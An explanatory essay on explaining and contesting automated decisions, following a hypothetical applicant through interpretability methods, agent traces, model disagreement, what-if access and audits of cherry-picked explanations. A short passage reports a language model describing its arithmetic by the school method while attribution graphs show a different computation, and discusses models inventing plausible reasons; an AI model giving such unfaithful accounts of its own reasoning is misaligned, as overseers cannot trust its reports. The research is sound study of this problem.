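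How the employer asks the question can matter as much as the CV, and editing Ana's CV would never reveal its effect. When Delaunay asked whether a patient needed "immediate care", all the models of moderate size or larger answered yes for most urgent patients who were not in immediate danger. These false alarms disappeared when he stated that the question excluded such patients. Asking two questions in one request changed 15% of one model's answers to the first kind of question.

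For models that write text, testing edits thoroughly takes a lot of computing. Delaunay's SHAP explanations use 512 versions of each input. At 200 runs per version, one explanation of Ana's rejection would take 102,400 runs. A small reasoning model on Delaunay's single graphics card took about 18.5 seconds per answer, so those runs would take about three weeks if run one after another. An employer would have to test a few likely factors instead, and it would be sensible to start with the ones Ana suspects.

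### Tracing the computation inside

Editing the input shows that a factor mattered, but not how it affected the output. Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, trace part of the computation between the two. A language model passes long lists of numbers through many layers, and a person can interpret few of those numbers. The researchers therefore train a substitute for part of each layer, built from "features" that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They run a prompt, record which features become active, and calculate how much each one contributes to later features and to the output. They then remove the weak links to make the graph simple enough for a person to study. To test the graph, they suppress or replace a feature in the original model and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the graph.

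A language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The graphs also gave direct evidence against a self-explanation. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the one. The graph instead showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit.

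*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the graphs gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were short, and a graph could take hours to interpret. The first graphs also did not explain how the model moves information from one word to another, a process called attention. Later in 2025 the researchers extended the method to attention, and others can now draw graphs for open models with free software. These improvements help researchers more than employers, because a CV and a chain of thought are much longer than the original prompts, and an employer that rents its model can't see inside it.

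There is also a risk of reading too much into the features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that a feature may help to reconstruct the model's internal numbers without being something the model uses. The step of suppressing features matters because it tests whether the model uses them.

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, prefer to train a model to be readable from the start. Their Steerling-8B has a layer of concepts just before its output. They compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained the model to recognise them. A separate part of the layer holds the remainder, which is whatever the concepts don't capture. The score for each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder. If Steerling wrote "reject" in response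 to Ana's CV, an employer might see that "limited experience" had added 1.4 to the score for that word, "career change" 0.6 and the unnamed remainder 0.3 (these numbers are invented).

The model can also trace an output to words in the input and to similar training data. Its design addresses the problem of choosing a default value when a feature, here a word, is removed. The model sees text with blanked-out words throughout training, so a blank is a normal input for it, whereas other methods can create inputs that describe people who could not exist.

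Making a language model readable seems to reduce its performance less than critics might expect. Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments with smaller models, adding the concepts reduced performance only slightly, even as computing power grew a thousandfold. But Steerling is small for a language model, with 8 billion adjustable numbers, and an employer can't judge from this comparison how much worse it would be than the best commercial models at reading CVs.

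The sum is exact only for the last step. It would show that "limited experience" counted against Ana, but not why the earlier layers, which are still an ordinary neural network, found that concept in her CV. If the model had misread her dates of employment, the sum would still be correct even though the concept was wrong.

### The case for withholding credit

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers are too ready to treat a language model's account of a decision as an explanation of it. He is writing about accounts of people's decisions. An employer would need such an account if a recruiter passed over Ana and it asked a chatbot to turn the recruiter's notes into reasons. The argument runs roughly as follows:

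1. Predicting a decision, giving a plausible reason for it and explaining it are different achievements, and each needs its own evidence.
2. The usual evidence for language models is that they predict decisions accurately, that their reasons are convincing, or that their written reasoning helps them to predict.
3. A system that predicted the decision and then made up a suitable reason could do all of these things.
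4. So this evidence doesn't show that the model's account identifies what produced the decision.
5. Researchers should credit a model only with the strongest claim that their evidence supports.

Researchers should therefore not yet credit language models with explaining decisions, though Wang doesn't think this is impossible in principle. To justify that credit, researchers would have to specify what the explanation is supposed to be right about, rule out the possibility that the model is only producing a plausible story, collect evidence suited to that claim, and limit their conclusion to the cases they tested.

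One objection is that people are no better at explaining their own decisions. Wang cites an experiment in which researchers secretly swapped the option a person had chosen, and many people gave convincing reasons for a choice they hadn't made. But psychologists responded to such findings by treating people's reports as data that need checking, so the comparison supports checking both people's and models' explanations. Another objection is that an explanation is good enough if it helps someone understand or contest a decision. Wang accepts this standard for explanations addressed to users, but it won't satisfy Ana, because a made-up reason would lead her to contest the wrong thing.

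The best reply applies when the model made the decision itself. Anyone with access to the model can rerun it with a different CV, whereas nobody can put the recruiter back in the same state of mind and show her one. Researchers can therefore test the third premise, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues did so by giving predictors another model's explanation of the same answer. Such an explanation is the kind of story Wang has in mind, and a model's own explanations did better by 2 to 4 points. This is slight evidence in favour of language models' explanations on average, but it doesn't establish that the explanation of any one decision is true.

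Wang's conditions work well as a test of the explanation in a single rejection letter. Suppose the employer tells Ana that the model rejected her for lack of leadership experience. To test this, the employer would add leadership experience to her CV and run the model on it a few hundred times. To rule out that any extra achievement would have helped, it would do the same with a version of the CV that instead adds something of the same length unrelated to leadership. If only the leadership experience raised her chances, the test would support the letter's explanation for this CV, this job and this version of the model.

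### Agents that take many steps

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search and deciding after each step what to do next. An employer might use one to read Ana's CV, look her up online, compare her with the job description and write a recommendation. Each step depends on the results of the earlier ones.

A faithful explanation of the agent's last step can miss an earlier mistake. Suppose the agent finds a news story about a fraud conviction, concludes that the story is about Ana, and recommends rejecting her because of it. An explanation that cites the conviction is faithful, because the recommendation does depend on it. But if the person convicted was someone else with the same name, the agent's mistake was matching the story to Ana.

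With an agent, some of what looks like random variation may have a cause that a tester can find. Suppose the agent also shortlists Ana in 110 of 200 runs, and the tester sorts the runs by whether it opened that news story:

| | Runs | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opened the story | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Did not open it | 120 | 94 | 78% |
| All runs | 200 | 110 | 55% |

The difference is 58 points with a standard error of about 6, so the story explains far more than Ana's name did. The tester should still confirm this by forcing the agent to open the story in some runs and blocking it in others, because the agent may open it mainly when it already doubts her, and those doubts could be lowering the rate.

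The result of testing an edit also depends on how much of the task is rerun. If the tester changes Ana's name and reruns the whole task, the agent will search for a different person and find different pages, so the result includes every effect of the name change. If the tester keeps the original search results and reruns only the last step, the result measures only how the name affects the agent's writing of the recommendation. A name could have no effect at the last step and a large effect overall, so an employer that tested only the last step could truthfully report finding no effect even though the name had influenced the recommendation. Because web pages change, rerunning the whole task may not reproduce the original decision even with the same name, so the employer has to save what the agent saw at each step.

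Even a low rate of unfaithful explanations adds up over many steps. If each explanation in a ten-step task had a 90% chance of being faithful, independently of the others, all ten would be faithful only about 35% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that biases may also compound when models work as agents, even if each effect is only a few points.

Sometimes the outcome isn't based on any reasoning. Delaunay tested a small reasoning model as a filter for malicious messages and limited how much text it could write. The model hit the limit on 39% of the malicious messages and 3% of the harmless ones, and the filter let every unfinished case through by default. If an employer's agent had a similar limit and treated unfinished applications as rejections, the true explanation for some rejections would be that the agent hit the limit before reaching a conclusion.

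## Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Once Ana has a true explanation of her refusal, she can accept the decision and use the explanation to qualify next time, which is recourse, or she can argue that the bank was wrong to refuse her. Contestability is her ability to show that the bank was wrong and have the decision reversed.

Huang and Grote point out that recourse is cooperative, since the applicant assumes that the model was right and the advice is honest. Contesting a decision is adversarial, because she suspects an error that the company may prefer not to find. She also needs different facts, since her best ground for complaint may be something she can't change, such as her age.

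*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) concludes that the standard kinds of explanation don't give a person sufficient grounds to overturn a decision. The paper defines precisely what it means for a decision to be wrong, and uses that definition to test researchers' common assumption that explanations help people contest decisions.

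### Wrong about Ana or wrong about her data

Suppose Ana's bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so it lends only to applicants with more than a 90% chance of repaying. Of every 100 people with exactly Ana's figures, 85 would repay. The bank is right by its own standard to refuse her, because her chance, judged from her data, is only 85%. But if Ana is one of the 85, the bank has refused someone who would have repaid.

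Now suppose that 95 of the 100 would repay, but the bank's model predicted fewer. The bank has misjudged what Ana's data support, and its refusal is a mistake even if she is one of the 5 who would default.

Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively contestable if it misjudges the person, and epistemically contestable if it misjudges what the person's data warrant. They add two weaker levels, which concern errors about people with similar data:

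| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the person | Relevant facts that the model didn't consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what her data warrant | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some similar case | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
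| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some similar case | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition |

All four levels use the bank's own aims and tolerance for risk as the standard, so Ana can't use them to argue that 90% is too strict or that the bank should count something other than repayment. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this limit because people settle most such disputes by negotiation, and a company will find it hard to reject an argument based on its own principles.

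### What a strange explanation proves

An explanation can look like evidence of a mistake when it conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit data that refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344, but would have approved her if she had asked for 38 more. Requests this similar should presumably get the same decision, and if anything the larger loan is riskier.

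If that intuition is correct, the model is wrong about one of the two requests, but the applicant doesn't know which. Perhaps the bank should have approved 1,344, or perhaps refused 1,382 as well.

One of the paper's counterexamples, restated here in terms of loans, shows this gap precisely. A lender wants to approve everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. For people below 50%, its model estimates twice the real chance. Above 50%, the estimate falls as the real chance rises.

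| Applicant's real chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Right decision |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |
| 74% | 52% | Approve | Approve |
| 80% | 40% | Refuse | Approve |

The applicant at 20% learns that the lender would have approved someone very like her, at 26%. She is right that the model made an error, but the error was approving the other person. The applicant at 80% gets the same kind of counterfactual, but in her case the error was the refusal. Both applicants were refused, with an estimate of 40% and an approved neighbour 6 points away, so the explanation does not distinguish their cases.

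The intuition may also be wrong. A lender can treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, however similar they are otherwise, because only the 18-year-old can legally take out the loan. Any cut-off also separates some people who are nearly identical. Ana's bank refuses a score of 47.9 and approves one of 48, but this alone doesn't show its cut-off is in the wrong place.

LIME gives even weaker evidence. In the German example, the line it fitted near the applicant's case sloped upwards, as if asking for more money made repayment more likely. If asking for more money actually makes repayment less likely, and the line fits closely enough, the model's probabilities must be wrong somewhere nearby. But a probability can be wrong without changing any decision. In the counterexample, the model estimates 80% for someone whose real chance is 60%, and its estimates fall where they should rise, yet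 it decides correctly about everyone within 10 points of her.

An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision about cases like the applicant's. In the German data, one model refused all 83 training applicants who had a certain checking-account status and wanted a loan for more than 31 months. Someone might object that a long loan is fine for a person with good savings. Ten applicants who met the anchor's conditions had good savings, so if the objection is correct, the model was wrong to refuse them.

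Freiesleben and colleagues' argument is weaker here. They count this too as proof only of an error somewhere nearby, but an applicant who is one of the ten can show more, because if everyone who meets the condition deserves a loan, so does she. Their counterexample avoids the problem by using a person whom the condition doesn't cover. Still, her case depends on the rule about savings, which she could have used without seeing the anchor. Correct rules of this kind are also rare, since large debts or an unstable job can outweigh almost any single strength.

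### When 30 of 100 models approve

Freiesleben and colleagues treat disagreement between equally accurate models as evidence against a decision. Suppose Ana's bank retrains its model 100 times on the same data, varying choices its analysts could reasonably have made differently, such as the random seed. Every version is accurate enough for the bank to use, but 30 approve Ana and 70 refuse her.

Her data warrant either a loan or a refusal. If they warrant a loan, the 70 are wrong, and if they warrant a refusal, the 30 are wrong. Either way, at least 30 of the 100 models are wrong about her:

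chance of error ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse) = min(0.30, 0.70) = 0.30

The estimated lower bound of 30% is the chance of error for a model picked at random, before anyone knows what that model decides. It doesn't mean that the bank's refusal of Ana had at least a 30% chance of being wrong. If her data warrant a refusal, the only models that make an error are those that approve her, and the bank's decision was right.

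The bound is also the same whichever side has the majority. Suppose 70 of the 100 models would approve another applicant, but the bank happened to use one of the 30 that refuse him. His bound is also 0.30, although his complaint is much stronger than Ana's. A company that reports disagreement should therefore report both the share of models that approve the applicant and the share that refuse.

The result depends on several premises:

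- The bank's data about Ana are correct.
- The bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used. A bank that picked its model because it was clearly more accurate could reject this premise.
- The models are a random sample of those the bank could reasonably have used. With 100 models, sampling error alone leaves the true share of approvals anywhere from about 21% to 39%. The estimate also tends to be too low when the sample is small, and with a single model it is always zero.

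Someone must also decide which models belong in the pool. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) includes every model whose error rate is within a chosen tolerance of a chosen reference model's, so a bank could reduce the disagreement by choosing a smaller tolerance. Freiesleben and colleagues instead require the models to come from the same selection process, which the bank still controls. Singh and Castillo note that results can also vary with the training data, which the bound holds fixed.

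A more basic objection is that if two models still disagree substantially, the bank can improve at least one of them. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) proves that two models which disagree substantially about many people can't both be as accurate as the data allow. Suppose one model gives a group of 2,000 applicants an average chance of repaying of 80%, and another gives the same group 92%. If 91% of them repaid, the first model's estimates were too low on average, and raising them by 11 points for that group makes the model more accurate. Repeating this step soon produces two models that agree about almost everyone. The method works because the corrected models don't have to be of the original type, such as weighted sums.

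*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* tested a practical version of the method on 25 models for each of four datasets. The method reduced the rate of disagreement by between 90% and 99.8%, with little change in accuracy. But it can't find errors caused by a bias that the models share, because the models agree on them. For example, if all 100 models refused Ana for the same bad reason, her bound would be zero.

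Reconciliation also depends on knowing who repaid, so it may not settle a disagreement about applicants the bank refused. Some disagreement would remain even with better data. Roth and colleagues give the hypothetical example of Kasey, who is among the last 1% of people on whom the models differ. They suggest referring such cases to experts or giving people the benefit of the doubt, which is practical for a company when there are few such cases.

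The 30 approvals are a good reason for someone at the bank to look at Ana's file, but they hardly prove that the bank should have lent to her. If a member of staff made the final decision, we also can't be sure how much the choice of model affected it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) observes that researchers have rarely tested whether disagreement between models affects the people who decide.

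### Wrong data and missing facts

Ana has a much stronger case if the bank's data are wrong. Suppose the €8,000 debt belongs to someone else with the same name. Without it she scores 40 + 8 = 48, and the bank would approve her under its own rule. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a decision is epistemically contestable if the model itself is correct. That is a lot to assume about any model, but Ana doesn't have to believe it, because the bank can reject the assumption only by doubting the model it used to refuse her.

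The error has to be large enough to change the decision. If only €5,000 of the debt belongs to the other person, Ana scores 40 − 4.5 + 8 = 43.5, and the refusal stands.

Counterfactuals are a poor way to find errors in the data behind a decision. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her ratio of debt to income. She would notice the error if the bank told her which ratio would have been enough, since hers is already lower. But the bank might equally well have sent her a counterfactual about something else. Showing her the data and asking whether they are correct would be simpler and more reliable.

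The data can also be correct but incomplete. Ana may have €20,000 in savings that the application form did not cover. Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact "overruling evidence" if taking it into account would reverse the decision, and compare such evidence to the drafts and notes that a student accused of cheating might show a professor. They appeal to the principle of total evidence, according to which people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have.

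To support this, they prove that the best possible model with the extra facts misjudges no more people, on average, than the best possible model without them. That is guaranteed only if the lender's threshold is a 50% chance of repayment. Suppose a bank lends only to people with at least a 90% chance of repaying, and 100 applicants each seem to have a 92% chance. It lends to all of them and 8 default. With the extra facts, the bank would see that half of them have a 96% chance and the other half 88%. It would lend to the first 50, 2 of whom would default, and refuse the other 50, 44 of whom would have repaid, so it would misjudge 46 people instead of 8.

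The bank is still better off with the new facts. A threshold of 90% makes sense if one default is as bad as refusing nine good customers. If each refusal of a good customer counts as 1 and each default as 9, the bank's mistakes total 8 × 9 = 72 before the new facts and 2 × 9 + 44 = 62 after them. So the principle holds if mistakes are weighted as the bank weights them, but the extra facts can still lead it to refuse more people who would have repaid.

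In practice, Ana's bank has no model that includes savings, so she has to persuade someone that €20,000 makes enough difference. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation, in which she has the best chance when the model is inaccurate or uncertain about her. Some mistakes will remain impossible to prove. For example, an applicant who is going to repay his loan by winning the lottery has no evidence of that today.

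### How explanations still help

Huang and Grote ask less of an explanation. They count a decision as contestable if the person has enough information to trigger a review, even if it isn't enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, the applicant who should have asked for 38 more has a good case, because she has shown that the bank needs to find out whether her refusal was the error, even though she can't prove that it was. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what the GDPR requires of explanations, similarly treats some understanding of a decision as necessary for contesting it.

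An explanation can also help people work out which facts to look for. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that the model wouldn't have predicted this if he weren't vegan. A vegan diet can cause fatigue through lack of iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual doesn't prove the prediction wrong, but without it he might never have thought to mention his diagnosis. He needs to know a good deal about nutrition to make the connection, though.

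In cases of discrimination, a counterfactual can be enough by itself to show that a decision was wrong. If an employer would have interviewed an applicant had he been white, with everything else the same, the applicant has grounds to demand that the employer revoke the decision, whether or not the model predicted his performance accurately. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such ethical grounds aside, so their conclusion about explanations doesn't cover these cases.

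But the applicant has to receive the right counterfactual. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on any counterfactual that shows dependence on a forbidden feature, even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have got him the interview. Checking each feature separately may not reveal the problem. An applicant might have got an interview if she had been a white man, but not if only her race or only her sex had been different. With five yes-or-no features there are 31 combinations of changes to check, and each further feature roughly doubles the number.

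In other cases the counterfactual is only part of the argument. Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs because of personality tests. To contest this, he had to show that a better test result would have got him an interview, that his illness had lowered his result, and that the illness didn't affect his work. Only the first, the counterfactual, is a fact about the model. Behm could support the last with reports from earlier jobs, which another applicant with the same counterfactual might not have had.

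### Letting Ana question the model

Huang and Grote therefore propose that people choose the counterfactuals themselves and test a limited number of them on the model. Freiesleben and colleagues propose something similar, which they call what-if access, and argue that EU law may already entitle people to it. Ana could enter her data without the debt and see that she would have passed.

The most detailed plan comes from Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to the version of the model that made it, and could then run up to 50 queries. Any of these results would be grounds for appeal:

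- A change that shouldn't matter reverses the outcome.
- It moves the person by more than 15 percentile points in the ranking.
- It moves someone who is already close to the threshold by more than 5 points.
- At least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination.

In Stewart's example, hiring software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The employer would have to justify the difference, though it wouldn't have to hire her.

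Some of these details need work. Stewart expects the limit of 50 queries to stop people from reconstructing the model, but if the answers include scores, 50 queries are enough to work out a simple weighted sum of up to 49 features. Four queries would reveal the whole rule at Ana's bank. The criterion of a reversed outcome fails when a language model's answers vary at random. If an employer's model shortlists Ana's CV 55% of the time, two runs of the same CV will give different outcomes about half the time, so she could win an appeal without changing her CV.

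People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient who knows everything about his own life but can't tell which part explains his headache. They suggest having case workers who know the law and the model help people choose their queries, which would add to the cost.

What-if access provides only part of the evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues ask for. It shows whether an error in the data or a suspicious feature affected the outcome. It can't show what other models would have decided, and Ana can't enter her savings if the model has no input for them.

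Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions to see whether access to evidence matters more than explanation. In the resolved cases, people won 101 of the 109 in which they had obtained evidence about the system, and 1 of the 11 in which they had not. When people had evidence, the quality of the company's explanation made almost no difference to the outcome. These figures are consistent with Stewart's argument but are weak evidence for it. Lawyers tend to take cases they can prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily in strong cases, so Stewart doesn't claim that access caused the wins. One person coded all the cases, and the number of resolved cases without evidence is 11 in one table and 13 in another.

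### Explanation and justification

Górski's argument for a right to legal justification has three steps:

1. Developers created technical explanations to meet their own needs, such as finding faults in a model.
2. Consumers need knowledge that they can use to protect their interests.
3. Weights, formulas and the raw output of methods such as SHAP don't give them that.

Górski concludes that if companies can satisfy the right to explanation with such material, the right becomes a "regulatory fiction", in which they comply formally and the consumer gains nothing. Even the full source code wouldn't help her. A company should instead justify its decision by setting out the facts of the case and the relevant laws and contract terms, and arguing from them to the result. We expect a judge to give reasons, not to describe which of her neurons fired, and under Polish law she can't simply report that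 an expert has decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that buys credit scores should have to meet the same standard.

His third step is too sweeping. A technical method can produce the sentence "without the debt, we would have approved you", and Ana can use it. Relying on justification alone is also risky, because a company can write a persuasive justification for a wrong decision. If the debt isn't Ana's, a well-argued letter about the dangers of lending to people in debt doesn't help her.

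Courts already treat whether a decision was adequately explained separately from whether it was right. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) explains that EU law regards inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, distinct from whether the decision was lawful in substance. Either the reasons or the decision can be sound without the other. In the United States, courts judge a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. A similar rule for lenders would stop Ana's bank from refusing her because of a score and then looking for a more respectable reason after she complains.

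Freiesleben and colleagues would let Ana hold the bank to its own principles, but she needs the bank's justification to know what they are. Suppose the bank has to write that it requires a 90% chance of repayment, and that it counts time in the job because people who have recently changed jobs are more likely to lose their income. Ana can then reply that this reason doesn't apply to her because she is a civil servant with a permanent contract.

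## How an outsider could check an explanation

Ana can argue with the bank's reason only if the bank gave her the real one, and the bank decides which reason to send. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lender has an incentive to give a rejected applicant an explanation she can't contest, because she might use a more revealing one to prove discrimination in court.

An outsider can confirm with one run of the model that €12,000 more income would have got Ana the loan. Checking whether the bank chose that explanation to avoid a more awkward one is much harder. On the bank's usual scale, the smallest change that would have got her the loan was 3 more years in her job, which the bank may prefer not to mention.

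### When an explanation is cherry-picked

An explanation specification is the full procedure for producing explanations: the model, the method that finds candidate explanations, the ranking, the tie-breaking rule and the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if the specification does not rank it first. Income does not rank first on the scale Ana's bank usually uses, so the bank has cherry-picked if it ranks changes by that scale but writes to her about income.

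Motive doesn't matter under this definition, so a clerk who sends the second-ranked explanation by mistake has also cherry-picked. A bank isn't cherry-picking if its specification has always excluded any mention of gender, so the definition is useful only if the specification is sound. Hinns and colleagues assume that it is and leave experts in each field to judge.

Their main example is the 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and €25,000 a year, for whom any of five changes would have been enough:

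| Altered profile | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---:|---:|
| €28,000, man, temporary job, aged 30 | **2** | 1.044 |
| €26,000, woman, permanent job, aged 31 | 3 | **1.025** |
| €35,000, man, temporary job, aged 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| €30,000, woman, permanent job, aged 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| €30,000, man, permanent job, aged 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

(The paper writes the distances as negative scores, such as −1.044 and −1.025, so that the highest score wins.)

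A lender that ranks profiles by the fewest changes is cherry-picking if it sends the profile of the woman aged 31 to avoid revealing that gender mattered. But it can look at all five profiles, choose that one, and then tell an auditor that it ranks by scaled distance. Scaled distance puts the same profile first, so an auditor who repeats the stated procedure will find nothing wrong. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, because the lender does not disclose the ranking it really used.

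The lender could also use the scaling to hide the choice. In the table, distances are calculated by dividing changes in income and age by their ranges across the woman's profile and these five (€10,000 and 5 years). A change of gender or job type counts as 1. The two closest profiles therefore have distances of √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044 and √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025. If the lender used the ranges among all its customers, say €200,000 and 50 years, the distances would be 1.0001 and 1.0002, and the profile that reveals gender would come first again.

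A cherry-picked explanation can also be good advice. In another of their examples, Alice learns that she would have got a loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and succeeds, without ever finding out that being a man would have been enough to get the loan the first time.

### What an auditor can see

Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access for auditors:

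| Access | What the auditor has | What she can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedural access | The stated model, method and ranking, with code and seeds | Whether the explanations follow the stated procedure |
| Partial procedural access | Some of these, such as the code without the seeds | Whether the explanations are compatible with it |
| Explanation-only access | The explanations the company sent | Very little |

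Even with full access, an auditor can check only what the company chooses to state. If she repeats the procedure and gets the same letter, she knows the bank could have produced the letter that way. But the bank might have tried 50 random seeds and reported the one whose result it liked.

An auditor can also prove cherry-picking more easily than she can rule it out. One candidate explanation that ranks higher than the one the company sent is enough to prove it. To rule it out, she would have to check every candidate, and if the method is random and nobody has fixed the seeds, another run might always produce a new one.

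Explanations alone can occasionally expose a false statement about the model. Suppose a bank claims to use a weighted sum of income and gender, but its letters advise women to earn more than €50,000 and men to earn less than that. In a weighted sum, extra income has the same effect on everyone's score, so the claim must be false. This check works only if a company claims to use a simple model, since a large neural network could produce almost any pattern.

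### How many cases to check

Hinns and colleagues acted as both company and auditor to test how easily an auditor could detect cherry-picked explanations. Their model used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They generated counterfactuals with a version of DiCE, a common method that copies randomly chosen values from other people's records. It starts by changing one feature, then changes more, and stops as soon as the model's prediction changes. They ran it with ten random seeds, which gave each person ten candidate explanations. The simulated company avoided explanations that changed sex, marital status or family relationship.

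When the company claimed to rank explanations by distance, the auditor could detect the cherry-picking in the first 10 cases, because some of the explanations were further from the person's real data than others the company could have sent. When it claimed to rank them by the number of features changed, she found no discrepancies in the first 10 cases and 8 in the first 100. Many explanations change the same number of features, so the company could usually find a harmless one that changed as few as any other.

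If 8% of explanations contain a detectable discrepancy and the auditor picks cases at random, the chance that 10 cases all look fine is 0.92¹⁰, or 43%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she needs the smallest n for which 0.92ⁿ is no more than 0.05, which is 36. Rarer problems require much larger samples:

| Share of explanations with a discrepancy | Chance that 10 random cases miss it | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
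|---:|---:|---:|
| 8% | 43% | 36 |
| 4% | 66% | 74 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

The 8% is an estimate from 100 people, so the true rate in that experiment could plausibly be from about 4% to 15%. The calculation also assumes that the auditor picks the cases. If the bank picks them, a clean sample is not evidence that the other cases are clean. An applicant who checks only her own letter has a sample of one, so even with full access she would have a 92% chance of missing a problem that affects 8% of cases.

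An auditor can't reliably detect cherry-picked explanations by comparing averages, because they aren't always worse than honest ones. Hinns and colleagues tested this on 500 people with 100 pairs of DiCE runs. Both runs in a pair used the same seeds, but one could change any feature and the other couldn't change the sensitive ones. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run produced explanations with fewer changes on average. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first change that works, so removing features can lead it to a simpler answer. An unusual average isn't good evidence of dishonesty, since switching to another version of DiCE made more difference than changing the seeds.

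### What applicants could learn by pooling their letters

Suppose thousands of applicants, perhaps organised by a charity, share their data and the decisions and explanations they received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many cases such a group would need. It treats a local explanation as a simple rule together with a region, the range of similar cases for which the rule is supposed to hold. Ana's letter might include the rule, for instance, that people with roughly her income and debts need 5 years in their job.

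The group can test this only on other applicants in the region. If one applicant in 1,000 has roughly Ana's income and debts, the group needs about 30,000 letters to find 30 such people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no way of combining the evidence avoids this problem in general. The number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ (lambda) is the share of applicants in the smallest region that any explanation covers.

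The region an explanation covers can be tiny. In one artificial example, the boundary between the model's decisions is curved, and any linear explanation of certain cases either is wrong about at least a sixth of the people in its region or covers a region containing at most 3^(1−d) of all people, where d is the number of features. That limit is one person in 9 with 3 features, and about one in 1.2 billion with 20.

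Explanations may be easier to check on real data than in this example. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors, which looks for conditions that cover as many people as possible, can give checkable explanations when there are only a few features. Their results don't cover SHAP, whose explanations have no clear region. The results also assume that the auditor can't choose the cases, whereas someone who can run the model on invented applicants could create 30 people like Ana in a minute. They conclude that auditors need more access to the model, and that people without it can never guarantee that explanations of complex models are trustworthy. Even explanations that passed the test could mislead, since companies can make explanation methods give harmless-looking results for a discriminatory model.

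### Committing to the procedure in advance

A company can't change its ranking to suit a particular applicant if it had to fix the specification before it made any decisions. It can fix the specification without publishing it by making a cryptographic commitment. The bank saves the specification in a file, adds a long random number, and computes the file's hash, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the file changes. It then publishes the hash with the date. Nobody can recover the file from the hash, but an auditor who later receives the file can compute its hash and compare it with the published one. Without the random number, outsiders could guess a rule as simple as the one Ana's bank uses by trying one rule after another until a hash matched.

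A commitment proves that the specification existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since. It would have stopped the lender in the table from switching to scaled distance after seeing the five profiles. But it doesn't prove that the bank followed the specification or that the specification is good. The bank could have tried 20 rankings on last year's applicants and committed to the one that mentioned gender least. It could also publish several commitments and later open the most convenient one, unless somebody keeps a register that allows only one current commitment for each system.

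Hinns and colleagues want companies to disclose all their random seeds and how much computation each search may use. They prefer a limit on the number of steps to a limit on time, because a search that stops after ten seconds may give a different answer on a faster computer. If a method has to be random, they suggest fixing the seeds in advance or combining the results from several seeds.

### Signed records and tamper-evident logs

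A commitment covers the procedure but not the decision about Ana. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes that a company also create a digitally signed evidence packet for every decision. Ana's would contain her three figures, the refusal, the explanation, the time, and the versions of the model and policy. Because the packet is signed, the bank can't later deny having created it or replace the explanation without detection.

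The bank stores the packets in a tamper-evident log called a Merkle tree. It computes a hash of each packet, combines the hashes in groups of 32, and repeats the combining until only one hash, the root, is left. It signs each root and links it to the previous one. 10,000 packets need three levels of combining, so an auditor can confirm that Ana's packet is in the log by recomputing three combined hashes. If the bank later changed her time in the job from 2 years to 1, the hashes above her packet would no longer match. The log protects her only if someone outside the bank has a copy of the root, because otherwise the bank could rebuild the whole log.

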